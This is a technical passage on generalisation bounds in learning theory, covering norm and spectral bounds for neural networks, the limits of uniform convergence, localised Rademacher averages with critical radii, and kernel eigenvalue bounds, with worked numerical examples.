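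Golowich, Rakhlin and Shamir (2017), in *Size-Independent Sample Complexity of Neural Networks*, avoid the exponential factor with a small change. As in the proof of the finite-class lemma, they bound the expected supremum by (1/λ) times the logarithm of the expected supremum of exp(λ · signed sum), and remove the layers inside the exponential. Each layer still costs a factor of 2, but the logarithm turns 2^l into l ln 2. Choosing the best λ then gives

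Rad_S(H) ≤ ( √(2l ln 2) + 1 ) M₁M₂⋯M_l R/√n.

At depth 20 the factor in brackets is 6.3, so the bound in the example falls from about 5,200 to 0.063.

The product of norms can still grow exponentially with depth. If each of 20 layers has Frobenius norm 2 instead of 1, the product is 2^20, or about a million. Golowich and colleagues acknowledge that their assumption is restrictive, and they prove a lower bound showing that some dependence on a product of norms is generally unavoidable. They also prove a depth-independent bound for suitably controlled norms, but it falls only as n^(−1/4). At n = 10,000, it could help only for networks with a hundred layers or more.

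### A cover for the whole network

The Frobenius norm can be much larger than the spectral norm, which is the largest factor by which a matrix lengthens any vector. Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky (2017), in *Spectrally-normalized margin bounds for neural networks*, use covering numbers to get a bound with the product of spectral norms. Let sⱼ be the spectral norm of Wⱼ, and let bⱼ be the sum of the Euclidean lengths of its rows. For every margin γ, the network's error exceeds the fraction of training examples with margin at most γ by at most a confidence term plus a term of order

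(R/(γ√n)) · s₁s₂⋯s_l · ( Σ (bⱼ/sⱼ)^(2/3) )^(3/2),

up to logarithms of n and the width.

The proof covers the possible outputs of the first layer on the sample. For each member of that cover, it covers the possible outputs of the second layer, and so on. Each later layer can magnify an earlier approximation error by at most its spectral norm, and the entropies of the layers add. Dividing the permitted error optimally among the layers produces the powers 2/3 and 3/2. The total entropy grows like 1/ε², as it does for linear predictors, so Dudley's integral again adds a factor of ln n.

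Since bⱼ is never smaller than sⱼ, the last factor is at least l^(3/2), which is about 89 at depth 20. The better bound depends on the shape of the matrices. In the table, n = 10,000, the inputs have norm at most 1, and the spectral bound's figures omit the margin, constants and logarithms.

| Network of depth 20 | Layer peeling (Golowich and colleagues) | Spectral cover |
|---|---|---|
| Each layer has Frobenius and spectral norm 1 | 0.063 | at least 0.89 |
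| 19 orthogonal 100 × 100 layers and an output row of norm 1 | 6 × 10^17 | about 83 |

An orthogonal 100 × 100 matrix has spectral norm 1 but Frobenius norm 10, so the Frobenius product is 10^19. The spectral bound is far smaller, but neither bound is a useful guarantee for the second network. In the spectral bound, bⱼ can also measure the distance from a fixed reference matrix, which helps with residual networks because their layers may stay close to the identity.

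Covers have two further advantages here. The bound applies to multiclass classifiers without an explicit factor for the number of classes, and *Adversarial Rademacher Complexity of Deep Neural Networks* (Xiao, Fan and colleagues, 2026) shows that similar covers work for adversarial risk. Bartlett and colleagues asked whether their theorem could be proved without covers. The peeling bound does not settle this question, because it uses Frobenius norms.

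The spectral bound may help to compare networks even when it is too large to give a useful guarantee. Bartlett and colleagues trained a version of AlexNet on CIFAR-10 with true labels and with random labels. The two networks had similar raw margins, but when the margins were divided by the complexity term in the bound, those of the network trained on random labels were clearly smaller.

### Why the network bounds are usually vacuous

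For networks that can fit random labels, norm limits give a useful bound only if training produces small norms. Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, measured the norms of five-layer networks trained on MNIST handwritten digits, with the weights updated after each example. The test error fell with the number of training examples n, like n^(−0.43). But the product of spectral norms grew roughly in proportion to n, and the spectral bound and a related one grew at least as fast as n^0.68. At these rates, ten times as much data would cut the error by a factor of 2.7 and raise the bounds by a factor of almost 5. The bounds behaved better when training used larger batches.

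Nagarajan and Kolter also proved that in some problems no choice of norm can help. Their simplest example is a linear classifier. Each input has a short part that determines the label and a D-dimensional part that is Gaussian noise, with D much larger than n. One pass of gradient descent adds up the training inputs, each multiplied by its label. On a training example, the short part contributes 4 to the margin, and the noise contributes about 32 because the weights contain a copy of it. On a new example, the noise is nearly orthogonal to the weights, so the margin is about 4 and the prediction is almost always correct.

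Reversing the noise in every training example gives a new sample that is exactly as likely as the old one. The margins on it are about 4 − 32 = −28, so the classifier gets every example wrong. A two-sided uniform bound must hold for this classifier on the new sample too, so it cannot be smaller than 1 − ε, even if the class contains only classifiers that the algorithm produces, all with test error at most ε. The ordinary margin bound also fails here, because the norm of the weights grows like √n and cancels the 1/√n, leaving a complexity term of about 1.9 at every sample size.

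This theorem concerns only specific constructed problems and two-sided bounds, and Nagarajan and Kolter say it does not rule out success with explicit regularisation such as weight decay. They also trained a wide ReLU network to separate two concentric spheres in 1,000 dimensions, and found a similar bad sample that the network misclassified completely.

Negrea, Dziugaite and Roy (2019), in *In Defense of Uniform Convergence*, reply that uniform convergence can still help when applied to a different predictor. They compare the trained predictor with a surrogate, for example one fitted to the same data with modified label noise. The surrogate belongs to a class with a small uniform gap, and the proof then bounds the difference between the two predictors. They use this to bound the risk of a classifier that fits its training data perfectly, even though a direct two-sided uniform bound fails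 for it.

Another reply is to restrict the supremum to fewer predictors. *Optimistic Rates* (2021) describes a result for linear regression with Gaussian data, where uniform convergence over only the low-norm predictors with zero training error gives a tight bound on their risk. In Nagarajan and Kolter's example, the same restriction would exclude the bad pairing, since the classifier does not fit the reversed sample. But exact fits are not always possible or desirable, so the goal in *Optimistic Rates* is a bound that also covers predictors with some training error.

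### Network bounds in 2025 and 2026

Theorists still use norm-based bounds. In their 2026 review, Jiao and colleagues use the argument of Golowich and colleagues to prove convergence rates for networks of any width, provided the norms and depth satisfy certain conditions. These analyses assume that training finds the exact minimiser within the norm limits, so they do not show that ordinary training keeps the norms small.

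*Learning in the Right Directions* (Rana, Das and colleagues, 2026) defines a Rademacher average over the weight updates that an optimiser could make from its current state, instead of over the hypothesis class. This average bounds the error from estimating the gradient on a small batch, and therefore how much one update reduces the expected loss. It does not bound the gap between the risk and the empirical risk of the final network.

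Low-rank adaptation, a fine-tuning method, gives a smaller class to analyse. It freezes the weights of a pretrained model and learns a correction to a d × d weight matrix as a product of two thin matrices with inner dimension r. *Tight Sample Complexity for Low-Rank Adaptation* (Arunan J, 2026) bounds the covering numbers of this class, applies Dudley's integral and then localises. If the best correction has rank at most r and the risk curves quadratically around it, the excess risk of empirical risk minimisation is at most of order rd (ln n)/n. The paper also gives a lower bound of order rd/n for a related regression problem, and conjectures that a chaining argument would remove the logarithm. As stated, the lower bound grows with r even if the best correction has a smaller rank r*. This cannot be right, because a method may always return a correction of rank r*, and another theorem in the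 paper gives the rate r*d/n for a suitably regularised method.

The upper bound is far too loose to give a useful number. For r = 8, d = 4,096 and n = 10,000, the ratio rd/n is about 3.3, and the leading constant includes a factor of 2^15. With all the other constants set to 1, the bound would fall below 1 only with about 26 billion examples.

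## Localised averages: faster rates from the good hypotheses alone

A bound that contains the Rademacher average of the whole loss class generally can't give a rate faster than 1/√n. But with enough data, empirical risk minimisation returns a hypothesis with small excess risk, which is its risk minus the lowest risk in the class. If small excess risk also forces a hypothesis's losses to be close to those of the best hypothesis, only a small part of the class matters. *Local Rademacher Complexities* (Bartlett, Bousquet and Mendelson, 2005) turned this idea into a general theorem with rates as fast as 1/n.

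### How small variance gives a fast rate

Let h* minimise the risk over H. The excess loss of h is g(z) = ℓ(h(x), y) − ℓ(h*(x), y), and its mean E g is the excess risk R(h) − R(h*). Write Ê g for the average of g over the sample. The empirical minimiser ĥ does at least as well as h* on the sample, so its excess loss ĝ has Ê ĝ ≤ 0, and therefore

R(ĥ) − R(h*) ≤ E ĝ − Ê ĝ.

This is the starting point of van der Laan (2026), in *A Researcher's Guide to Empirical Risk Minimization*, who then considers what would follow if ĥ were a fixed hypothesis. Bernstein's inequality would limit the right-hand side to about √(2vx/n) with probability 1 − e^(−x), where v is the variance of the excess loss. (There is also a term of order x/n.) If all we know about v is that it is at most 1, the result is a slow rate. But suppose that v is at most B times the excess risk e, for some constant B. Then e ≤ √(2Bex/n),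 and solving for e gives

e ≤ 2Bx/n.

At n = 10,000 and 95% confidence, the first bound is 0.024 for v = 1, and the second is 0.0024 for B = 4.

The variance condition, also called the Bernstein condition, requires that Var(g) ≤ B · E g for the excess loss g of every h in H. Because ĥ depends on the data, the proof also needs a version of Bernstein's inequality that holds for many functions at once.

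### Where the variance condition comes from

Take squared loss with |h(x) − y| ≤ 1, and let f₀(x) be the mean of y given x. Expanding the squares gives

R(h) − R(h*) = E(h − h*)² + 2 E[(h − h*)(h* − f₀)].

If H is convex, we can move a little way from h* towards h without leaving the class. This can't lower the risk, because h* minimises it, so the last term is not negative. The excess risk is therefore at least E(h − h*)². The loss has slope at most 2, so the variance of the excess loss is at most 4 E(h − h*)², and the condition holds with B = 4.

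Convexity of the class matters here. Let the class contain only the constants 0 and 1, and let y equal 1 with probability 0.505 and 0 otherwise. The constant 0 has excess risk 0.01, but its excess loss is always 1 or −1, so B must be about 100. B grows without bound as the probability approaches 1/2. With n = 10,000 examples, the minimiser is the wrong constant about 16% of the time, and its excess risk is then 0.01, or 1/√n. If the class instead contains every constant between 0 and 1, the minimiser is the sample mean and its expected excess risk is only 0.000025.

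In classification with the 0–1 loss, the condition can come from low label noise. Suppose that h* predicts the more likely label at every input, and that the less likely label never has probability above q < 1/2. Wherever h disagrees with h*, its expected loss is higher by at least 1 − 2q. The excess loss is ±1 at those inputs and 0 elsewhere, so

E g² = P(h ≠ h*) ≤ E g/(1 − 2q).

With 10% noise, B is 1.25, and with 49% noise it is 50. Enno Mammen and Alexandre Tsybakov studied a weaker condition that allows inputs whose two labels are almost equally likely, if such inputs are rare enough. The variance is then at most a constant times (E g)^a, for some a between 0 and 1. The calculation for a fixed hypothesis gives a rate of n^(−1/(2−a)), which lies between the slow rate and 1/n.

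The variance condition also holds when some predictor has zero risk. If losses lie in [0,1] and h* has no loss, then g² ≤ g and B = 1. Koltchinskii and Panchenko's original localised bound needed such a predictor. Without one, the losses themselves still satisfy a variance condition, because their variance is at most their mean. Bartlett and colleagues use this to bound the excess risk by a constant times √(R(h*) r) + r, where r is a critical radius, defined below. With r = 0.01, this expression is 0.01 if the best risk is zero and about 0.042 if the best risk is 0.1. Pascal Massart's idea of working with excess losses avoids this dependence on the best risk.

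### Localised averages and the critical radius

For a class G of functions, such as the excess losses, the localised Rademacher average at r is

E sup { (1/n) Σ σᵢ g(zᵢ) : g in G, E g² ≤ r }.

We want r to be as small as possible while still including the excess loss of ĥ, but the size of this excess loss is what we are trying to bound. Koltchinskii (2006), in *Local Rademacher complexities and oracle inequalities in risk minimization*, describes an iterative way round this. A bound for the whole class first gives an upper bound on the excess risk of ĥ. We can then discard every hypothesis whose excess risk is larger than this and bound the gap again over those that remain. This gives a smaller upper bound, and we repeat the process until it stops improving. The result is tight only if hypotheses of small excess risk are close together, which is not the case when several different hypotheses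 minimise the risk.

The stopping point is well defined if the localised average grows slowly enough with r. A function ψ(r) is sub-root if it is non-negative and non-decreasing, and ψ(r)/√r is non-increasing, so multiplying r by 4 at most doubles ψ(r).

Localised averages have this property if G is star-shaped, meaning that it contains tg whenever it contains g and 0 ≤ t ≤ 1. To see why, take r₁ < r₂ and let g achieve the supremum at r₂ for a given sample and signs. The function √(r₁/r₂) g is also in G, and its second moment is at most r₁. So the supremum at r₁ is at least √(r₁/r₂) times the supremum at r₂, and taking expectations proves the claim. If a class is not star-shaped, adding all the functions tg gives its star hull. For a class with values in [−1, 1], Bartlett and colleagues show that the metric entropy of the star hull at radius ε is at most that of the original class at radius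 ε/2, plus about ln(2/ε + 1).

Every sub-root function that is not identically zero crosses the line ψ(r) = r at exactly one positive r. It can't jump down, because it is non-decreasing, or up, because ψ(r)/√r is non-increasing, so it is continuous. Now write

ψ(r)/r = (ψ(r)/√r) · (1/√r).

The first factor never increases and the second strictly decreases, so the product is strictly decreasing wherever it is positive. It tends to infinity as r approaches zero and to zero as r grows, so it equals 1 at exactly one point r*, called the critical radius. For r above r*, ψ(r) ≤ √(r r*), which the main proof will use.

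### A k-dimensional class

Suppose G lies in a k-dimensional linear space of functions. Choose a basis φ₁, …, φₖ that is orthonormal under the data distribution, so that E φⱼ² = 1 and E φᵢφⱼ = 0 for i ≠ j. If g = Σ aⱼφⱼ, then E g² = Σ aⱼ², and the limit E g² ≤ r says that the vector a has length at most √r. The signed average of g is a·u, where

uⱼ = (1/n) Σ σᵢ φⱼ(xᵢ).

The supremum over a is at most √r ‖u‖. Each uⱼ has mean square 1/n, so the expected length of u is at most √(k/n), and the localised average is at most √(rk/n). Setting this equal to r gives

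r* = k/n.

With k = 100 and n = 10,000, the critical radius is 0.01, while the global bound, with r = 1, is 0.1. *Risk Bounds and Rademacher Complexity in Batch Reinforcement Learning* (Duan, Jin and Li, 2021) gives a critical radius of at most 2k/n for linear classes. *Accelerating Single-Pass SGD for Generalized Linear Prediction* (2026) uses a similar calculation.

The numbers also illustrate Koltchinskii's repetition. If we ignore constants and confidence terms and take B = 1, the first bound on the excess risk is 0.1. Putting r = 0.1 into √(rk/n) gives 0.032, and further rounds give 0.018, 0.013 and 0.0115, converging to 0.01. Each round replaces the bound's ratio to this limit with its square root, so a few rounds bring the bound close to 0.01.

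Localisation doesn't improve every calculation. The linear predictors in k = 1,000 dimensions from earlier sections have a global average of at most 0.01 at n = 10,000, because their norm is limited. Using the dimension alone would give a critical radius of 0.1, which is worse. Combining the two bounds gives the smaller of k/n and 1/√n, so localising through the dimension helps only when n exceeds k², which is a million examples here. For kernel classes, the eigenvalues of the kernel can give a better bound than either.

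### The main theorem

Let G be a class of functions with values in [a, b] such that E g² ≤ B · E g for every g in G. This implies the variance condition, because the variance is at most the second moment. Let ψ be a sub-root function with fixed point r*, and suppose that for every r ≥ r*, ψ(r) is at least B times the localised average of the star hull of G. Bartlett and colleagues prove that for any K > 1 and x > 0, with probability at least 1 − e^(−x), every g in G satisfies

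E g ≤ (K/(K − 1)) max(Ê g, 0) + 6K r*/B + (11(b − a) + 5BK) x/n.

When G is the class of excess losses, we can drop the first term for the empirical minimiser, because Ê ĝ ≤ 0. We can then let K approach 1, so the excess risk is at most 6r*/B plus a term of order x/n. If the localised average is √(rk/n), then ψ(r) = B√(rk/n) and r* = B²k/n, so the main term is 6Bk/n.

The printed theorem has Ê g without the maximum. It can't hold in that form when the sample average is negative, because the first term would fall without limit as K approaches 1, while E g is never negative. The proof supports the version above. With the paper's choices, it gives constants of about 7, 21 and 6.4 instead of 6, 11 and 5, but the same rate.

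The placement of constants varies between papers, so a critical radius from one paper needs converting before it is used in another paper's theorem. Van der Laan leaves B out of the fixed-point equation and multiplies the final bound by B. He also measures the radius as a norm δ, so δ² corresponds to r. Arunan J includes the Lipschitz constant L of the loss in the equation, defining the critical radius as the smallest r at which the localised average is at most r/L. For a k-dimensional class this gives L²k/n.

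### Talagrand's inequality and the proof

McDiarmid's inequality, which completed the global bounds, allows for the largest possible change in a loss and ignores the variance. Michel Talagrand's concentration inequality uses the variance. Let V be the largest value of E g − Ê g over a class with range b − a and variances at most r. In the form proved by Olivier Bousquet, the inequality states that with probability at least 1 − e^(−x),

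V ≤ E V + √( (2x/n)(r + 2(b − a) E V) ) + (b − a)x/(3n).

For a single function, this is essentially Bernstein's inequality. With a range of 1, r = 0.01, n = 10,000 and 95% confidence, the term √(2xr/n) is 0.0024, whereas McDiarmid's term is 0.012. Koltchinskii thinks a fully general theory probably cannot avoid inequalities of this type, though many particular problems have simpler proofs.

By symmetrisation, E V is at most twice the Rademacher average of the class. Splitting the square root then gives, for any α > 0,

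V ≤ 2(1 + α) Rad + √(2rx/n) + (b − a)(1/3 + 1/α) x/n.

This bound is no better than the global one when applied to the whole class, because r is then a constant. The proof therefore scales down the functions with large second moments before applying the bound.

We rescale each g to g̃ = g · r/max(r, E g²). This leaves functions with E g² ≤ r unchanged and shrinks the others so that their second moment is at most r. Every g̃ also lies in the star hull, so the rescaled class has a Rademacher average of at most ψ(r)/B.

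Since ψ(r) ≤ √(r r*) for r ≥ r*, Talagrand's inequality bounds the largest gap over the rescaled class by A√r + C, where A is of order √r*/B + √(x/n) and C is of order (b − a)x/n.

We choose r so that A√r + C = r/(BK). This equation is quadratic in √r, and its solution makes r/(BK) of order K r*/B + (b − a + BK)x/n.

**Undo the rescaling.** If E g² ≤ r, then g̃ = g and E g ≤ Ê g + r/(BK). If E g² > r, multiplying the inequality for g̃ by E g²/r gives

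E g ≤ Ê g + E g²/(BK) ≤ Ê g + E g/K,

which rearranges to E g ≤ (K/(K − 1)) Ê g. Together, the two cases prove the theorem. The second can't occur for the empirical minimiser, since it would make E ĝ at most zero, while the variance condition makes it positive. So the minimiser's excess loss must belong to the localised class, although the proof never assumed this.

A second version of the theorem avoids the star hull by dividing the class into slices of functions with second moments up to r, from r to 4r, from 4r to 16r and so on, and scaling down the functions in each slice by a suitable power of 4. Since ψ at most doubles from one slice to the next while the scaling falls by a factor of 4, the contributions form a geometric series with a total of at most 5ψ(r)/B. This factor of 5 is squared in the final bound, and the width of the slices adds another factor of 4, so the constant in front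 of r* rises from about 7 to 704.

### From excess losses to predictions

The theorem needs the localised average of the excess losses, but the k-dimensional calculation applies to the hypotheses. Contraction connects them if we measure the size of an excess loss by the distance between predictions. Let the loss be L-Lipschitz in the prediction. Then E g² ≤ L² E(h − h*)², and we localise by requiring the right-hand side to be at most r. Subtracting the fixed loss of h* doesn't change a Rademacher average, so contraction bounds the localised average of the excess losses by

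L · E sup { (1/n) Σ σᵢ (h(xᵢ) − h*(xᵢ)) : E(h − h*)² ≤ r/L² }.

In a k-dimensional space, this is at most L√((r/L²)k/n) = √(rk/n), so L cancels.

The theorem also requires the distance between predictions to be small when the excess risk is small, so the loss needs curvature. If the second derivative of the loss in the prediction is at least 2κ and H is convex, then by the argument for squared loss, κ E(h − h*)² is at most the excess risk, and we can take B = L²/κ. Squared loss has κ = 1. For logistic loss, κ depends on the range of predictions. It is about 0.098 on [−1, 1] but only about 0.0033 on [−5, 5], so B rises from about 10 to about 300.

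Hinge loss is piecewise linear, so it has no curvature that could give a faster rate. *Elite-Driven Support Vector Machines for Classification* (2026) assumes a variance condition for it directly and improves its global bound from order 1/√n to 1/n. Another option is to add curvature with a quadratic penalty of weight λ. Van der Laan shows that this adds a bias of order λ and an estimation error of order r*/λ. The best choice, λ = √r*, gives a total error of order √r*. For a k-dimensional class this is √(k/n), so without further assumptions the penalty doesn't produce a fast rate.

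Neural networks with squared loss present a different difficulty, because they don't form a convex class. But if the best network h* is close to the true regression function f₀, the inequality (s + t)² ≤ 2s² + 2t² gives

E(h − h*)² ≤ 2(R(h) − R(h*)) + 4 E(h* − f₀)².

The curvature condition then holds up to an approximation error. *Fast Statistical Rates for Flow Matching without Curvature Assumptions* (2026) uses an approximate variance condition of this kind to analyse flow matching, which trains generative models by regression. The paper carries the error through the proof and adds a covering bound for the networks to get a statistical error of order 1/n, up to logarithmic factors.

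Duan and colleagues apply localisation to fitted Q-iteration, which learns to make decisions from recorded data by solving a sequence of regressions. If the class can represent every regression target, their bound on the mean squared error improves from order 1/√n to order 1/n for typical parametric classes. If the class can represent the targets only up to an error η, the bound also contains η and a term of order √(η/n).

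The localised bound has a faster rate than the global one, but its constants are much larger. For squared loss, B is 4, and the sliced version of the theorem, which is the version that works with contraction, has a main term of 704 · 4 · k/n. With k = 100 and n = 10,000, this is about 28, although the excess risk can't exceed 1. The global method gives 4√(k/n) = 0.4 before the confidence term. With the same k, the localised bound is smaller only when n exceeds about 50 million. The k/n rate is still right, since in least squares with fixed inputs, a correct k-dimensional model and independent noise of variance σ², the expected excess risk is exactly σ²k/n.

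### Localised covering numbers

Covers can be localised as well. Statisticians such as Sara van de Geer derived fast rates from metric entropy before localised Rademacher averages existed. If every function in the localised class has root mean square at most √r, Dudley's entropy integral stops at √r instead of at the width of the whole class.

Dudley's integral uses the second moment on the sample, but the localised class limits the second moment under the distribution, so the two must be compared. If |g| ≤ b, squaring is 2b-Lipschitz on the values of g. Symmetrisation and contraction then show that, in expectation, the largest sample second moment exceeds r by at most 4b times the localised average. When r is at or above the critical radius, this excess is at most a constant multiple of r, so the two ways of localising agree up to constants.

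van der Laan uses entropy integrals of this kind to find the critical radii of standard classes. The table gives several, rewritten in terms of r and without constants, along with the k-dimensional class.

| Class | Bound on the localised average | Critical radius |
|---|---|---|
| k-dimensional linear space | √(rk/n) | k/n |
| Linear predictors with s nonzero weights out of p | √(rs ln(ep/s)/n) | s ln(ep/s)/n |
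| VC dimension v | √(rv ln(1/r)/n) | v ln(n/v)/n |
| Monotone functions on [0,1] | r^(1/4)/√n | n^(−2/3) |
| Functions of d variables with m bounded derivatives, m > d/2 | r^(1/2 − d/(4m))/√n | n^(−2m/(2m+d)) |

At n = 10,000, the critical radius is about 0.002 for monotone functions and 0.0006 for functions of one variable with two bounded derivatives. The global averages of both classes are of order 0.01. When the metric entropy grows faster than 1/ε², most of the truncated integral comes from its finest scales, so lowering the upper limit to √r barely reduces it, and this method gives no better rate than the global one.

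For many classes, localised covers and localised Rademacher averages give the same rate. The constants can still differ considerably, because solving for the fixed point squares them. If the localised average is at most c√(rk/n), the critical radius is c²k/n. For a k-dimensional space, the volume bound on covers and Dudley's integral with the factor 12 give c of about 16, so the critical radius is about 260 times larger than the one from direct calculation. With k = 100 and n = 10,000, the radius is 2.6 using covers and 0.01 using direct calculation.

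Covers can also add logarithmic terms to a bound. Van der Laan's general entropy bound has an extra term of order (ln n)/n, which comes from covering the star hull. This term is negligible for smooth functions, whose critical radius is larger, but it can exceed k/n for a linear class of small dimension k. For convex classes, the guide also gives a bound that uses the localised average of the hypotheses directly and reduces the extra term to (ln ln n)/n.

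Localised Rademacher averages also have a practical advantage, since one can estimate them from the training data by replacing second moments under the distribution with those on the sample. The covering bounds in the table don't adapt to the data in this way. Theorists also use critical radii outside prediction. *Policy Improvement with Terrible but Valid Instruments* (Lin and Syrgkanis, 2026) uses one to bound how much sampling error can reduce the benefit of a policy change estimated from observational data.

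## Computing a localised bound, and when localisation fails

A k-dimensional class has a critical radius of order k/n, which gives no bound for a kernel class with infinitely many dimensions. But at any given sample size, such a class behaves as if it had a finite number of dimensions, which is determined by the eigenvalues of the kernel.

### The eigenvalue bound for kernel classes

Let H be the set of kernel predictors with norm at most 1. The kernel and the data distribution determine functions φ₁, φ₂, … that are orthonormal under the distribution, and eigenvalues λ₁ ≥ λ₂ ≥ … that sum to E k(x, x). Every h in H has the form Σ aⱼ√λⱼ φⱼ with Σ aⱼ² ≤ 1, and its second moment is E h² = Σ λⱼaⱼ².

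If we keep only the h with E h² ≤ r, then Σ (λⱼ/r)aⱼ² ≤ 1. Adding the two constraints gives

Σ aⱼ² max(1, λⱼ/r) ≤ 2.

The signed average of h is Σ aⱼ√λⱼ uⱼ, where uⱼ is the signed average of φⱼ and has mean square 1/n. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality it is at most √2 times the square root of Σ min(r, λⱼ)uⱼ². Taking expectations,

localised average ≤ √( (2/n) Σ min(r, λⱼ) ).

Bartlett and colleagues quote this bound, and a lower bound of the same form, from earlier work by Shahar Mendelson. The two bounds differ only by a constant factor when r and λ₁ are at least 1/n.

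Suppose λⱼ = j⁻² and n = 1,000,000. About 1/√r of the eigenvalues exceed r, and they contribute √r to the sum. The rest add up to about √r as well. The localised average is therefore about 2r^(1/4)/√n, and setting this equal to r gives a critical radius of 0.00025. Without localisation the sum is π²/6 and the bound is 0.0018. (The direct calculation for the whole class avoids the factor √2 and gives 0.0013.)

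A simpler version of the bound shows where the improvement comes from. For any J, the first J terms of the sum are at most r each, so solving for the fixed point gives

r* ≤ 2J/n + √( (2/n) Σ λⱼ over j > J ).

The first J directions contribute as much to the bound as a J-dimensional class would, and the remaining directions contribute as much as a global Rademacher average over a much smaller class. In the example, the best J is 50, which gives 0.0001 + 0.0002 = 0.0003.

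The table gives the order of the radius for different rates of eigenvalue decay. Van der Laan lists n^(−2α/(2α+1)) for polynomial decay, λⱼ = j^(−2α) with α > 1/2, and Bartlett and colleagues give the order for exponential decay.

| Eigenvalues | Order of the critical radius | Radius at n = 1,000,000 | Global bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| j⁻² | n^(−2/3) | 0.00025 | 0.0018 |
| j⁻⁴ | n^(−4/5) | 0.000034 | 0.0015 |
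| e^(−j) | (ln n)/n | 0.000022 | 0.0011 |

As α approaches 1/2, the rate falls to 1/√n and localisation gains nothing.

### Finding the radius from the data

The eigenvalues λⱼ depend on the unknown distribution, but the sample supplies estimates of them. Form the n × n Gram matrix with entries k(xᵢ, xⱼ)/n and let λ̂ⱼ be its eigenvalues. Bartlett and colleagues prove the same bound with λ̂ⱼ in place of λⱼ, for the empirical average over functions whose second moment on the sample is at most r. For suitable losses and a kernel with k(x, x) ≤ 1, the excess risk of the empirical minimiser is then at most a constant times

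J/n + √( (1/n) Σ λ̂ⱼ over j > J ) + x/n,

for the best J, with probability at least 1 − 6e^(−x).

With a million examples, the Gram matrix has 10¹² entries, or 8 terabytes in double precision. But computing the bound requires only the J largest eigenvalues and the trace, which is the average of k(xᵢ, xᵢ). If an algorithm underestimates the leading eigenvalues, the remainder is too large, so the bound is looser but still valid.

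Other classes need a more general method. Bartlett and colleagues replace each unknown quantity with one from the sample. They average over the signs alone, measure second moments on the sample, and centre the localised class at the empirical minimiser ĥ, because nobody knows h*. Take a convex class with values in [−1, 1] and a 1-Lipschitz loss for which E(h − h*)² is at most the excess risk. (For other Lipschitz constants it is safer to rescale the loss first, because the printed proof loses a factor of L².) The empirical function is then

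ψ̂(r) = 20 E_σ sup { (1/n) Σ σᵢh(xᵢ) : Ê(h − ĥ)² ≤ 2,829r } + 31x/n.

If r̂ is its fixed point, the excess risk of ĥ is at most 705r̂ + 38x/n with probability at least 1 − 4e^(−x).

The figure of 2,829 arises because the class around ĥ must contain the one around h*, and the localised theorem, with its constant of about 700, is the only available bound on the distance between ĥ and h*. In a k-dimensional class, r̂ can be as large as 1.1 million times k/n, and the guarantee multiplies that by 705. The method therefore keeps the rate, but its bound is too large to be useful at realistic sample sizes. Bartlett and colleagues see no reason to think their constants are optimal, and they suggest using the eigenvalue version as a heuristic for choosing a kernel. In a simpler setting, without centring at ĥ, they show that if B is at most 10 and the true radius is not too small, the empirical radius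 is between 1 and 3,969 times the true one with high probability.

Repeated substitution solves the fixed-point equation, as it did for the k-dimensional class. In the kernel example with known eigenvalues, starting at r = 1 gives 0.0018, 0.00041, 0.00029 and 0.00026. Koltchinskii and Panchenko's original method also iterated, but each round needed its own probability statement, so N rounds had a total failure probability of 2Ne^(−x). About log₂ log₂(n/x) rounds are enough, which is five or six here. Gábor Lugosi and Marten Wegkamp later centred the class at ĥ, but their radius included 15 times the training loss of ĥ. With noisy labels that loss does not vanish, so the localised class never shrinks.

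For the 0–1 loss, each evaluation of the localised average reduces to a weighted classification problem. For a multiplier μ ≥ 0, example i gets the label sign(σᵢ + μyᵢ) and the weight |σᵢ + μyᵢ|, and the task is to minimise the weighted error. At μ = 0 this is the coin-toss experiment from the global theory. A larger μ gives more weight to examples whose coin toss agrees with the true label, which penalises hypotheses with high training error. The minimisation is as hard as in the coin-toss experiment.

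### No variance condition

If the variance condition does not hold for any moderate constant B, the localised theorem is useless, and we have to use the global bound, with its slow rate. A warning sign is a pair of hypotheses that have almost equal training loss but disagree on a large share of the examples.

When the slow rate is already the best possible, no change to the proof can improve it. In *Sharp Analysis of Random Fourier Features in Classification*, Li (2021) studies kernel classification with Lipschitz losses such as the hinge loss, and obtains a rate of 1/√n in general and 1/n under the low-noise condition described earlier. Li's method also avoids the Gram matrix by approximating the kernel with random features. The fast rate needs more features than the slow rate, for which about √n ln n are enough under a regularity condition on the best predictor. That is roughly 14,000 features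 for a million examples, before constants.

### Non-convex classes

With squared loss, the variance condition can fail because the class is not convex, as in the earlier example with only the constants 0 and 1. *A Tight Excess Risk Bound via a Unified PAC-Bayesian-Rademacher-Shtarkov-MDL Complexity* (2017) points out that empirical risk minimisation is suboptimal for such classes, so a better analysis of it would not help and a different learner is needed.

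Jean-Yves Audibert's star estimator first finds the empirical minimiser ĝ in H, then minimises the empirical risk again over all line segments from ĝ to other members of H. In the two-constant example, where y is 1 with probability 0.505, the segment is the interval from 0 to 1. The second step returns the sample mean, whose risk is about 0.25, while the better constant has risk 0.495. The final predictor may lie outside H.

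Audibert analysed finite classes. Liang, Rakhlin and Sridharan (2015), in *Learning with Square Loss*, extended the analysis to arbitrary ones. They prove by plane geometry that the star estimator ĥ satisfies

Ê(h − y)² − Ê(ĥ − y)² ≥ c Ê(ĥ − h)² for every h in H,

with c = 1/18 in general. If H is convex, the second step changes nothing and c = 1. The usual argument uses only the fact that ĥ does at least as well as h* on the sample. Here it does better by an amount that grows with the distance between them. Carrying that amount through symmetrisation and contraction leads to the offset Rademacher complexity,

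E sup over g of (1/n) Σ [ σᵢg(xᵢ) − c′g(xᵢ)² ],

where g ranges over differences between predictors and c′ is a smaller constant. The squared term penalises large functions, so the supremum localises itself and there is no fixed point to find.

For a class of N functions, since E exp(λσa) ≤ exp(λ²a²/2), choosing λ = 2c′ makes the expected exponential of λ times the bracketed sum at most 1 for each function. The offset complexity is therefore at most (ln N)/(2c′n), which is the fast rate, whereas the ordinary Rademacher average is of order √(ln N/n). For a k-dimensional linear class, the supremum is an explicit quadratic in the signs σ, with expectation k/(4c′n).

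For larger classes, Liang and colleagues use covers. Their bound adds a term ln N₂(γ)/n, for a cover at a chosen scale γ, to Dudley's integral over smaller scales. If the metric entropy grows like ε^(−p) with p < 2, the best γ gives the rate n^(−2/(2+p)), which for p = 1 matches the rate of the kernel with eigenvalues j⁻². For p > 2 the rate is n^(−1/p), the same as for global chaining.

The bound on the expected excess risk requires bounded predictions and noise. The high-probability version allows both to be unbounded, but requires the sample second moment of every function in an enlarged class to be at least 1 − c/4 times its true second moment. With c = 1/18 this factor is 71/72, which may take many examples to satisfy.

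### An approximate variance condition

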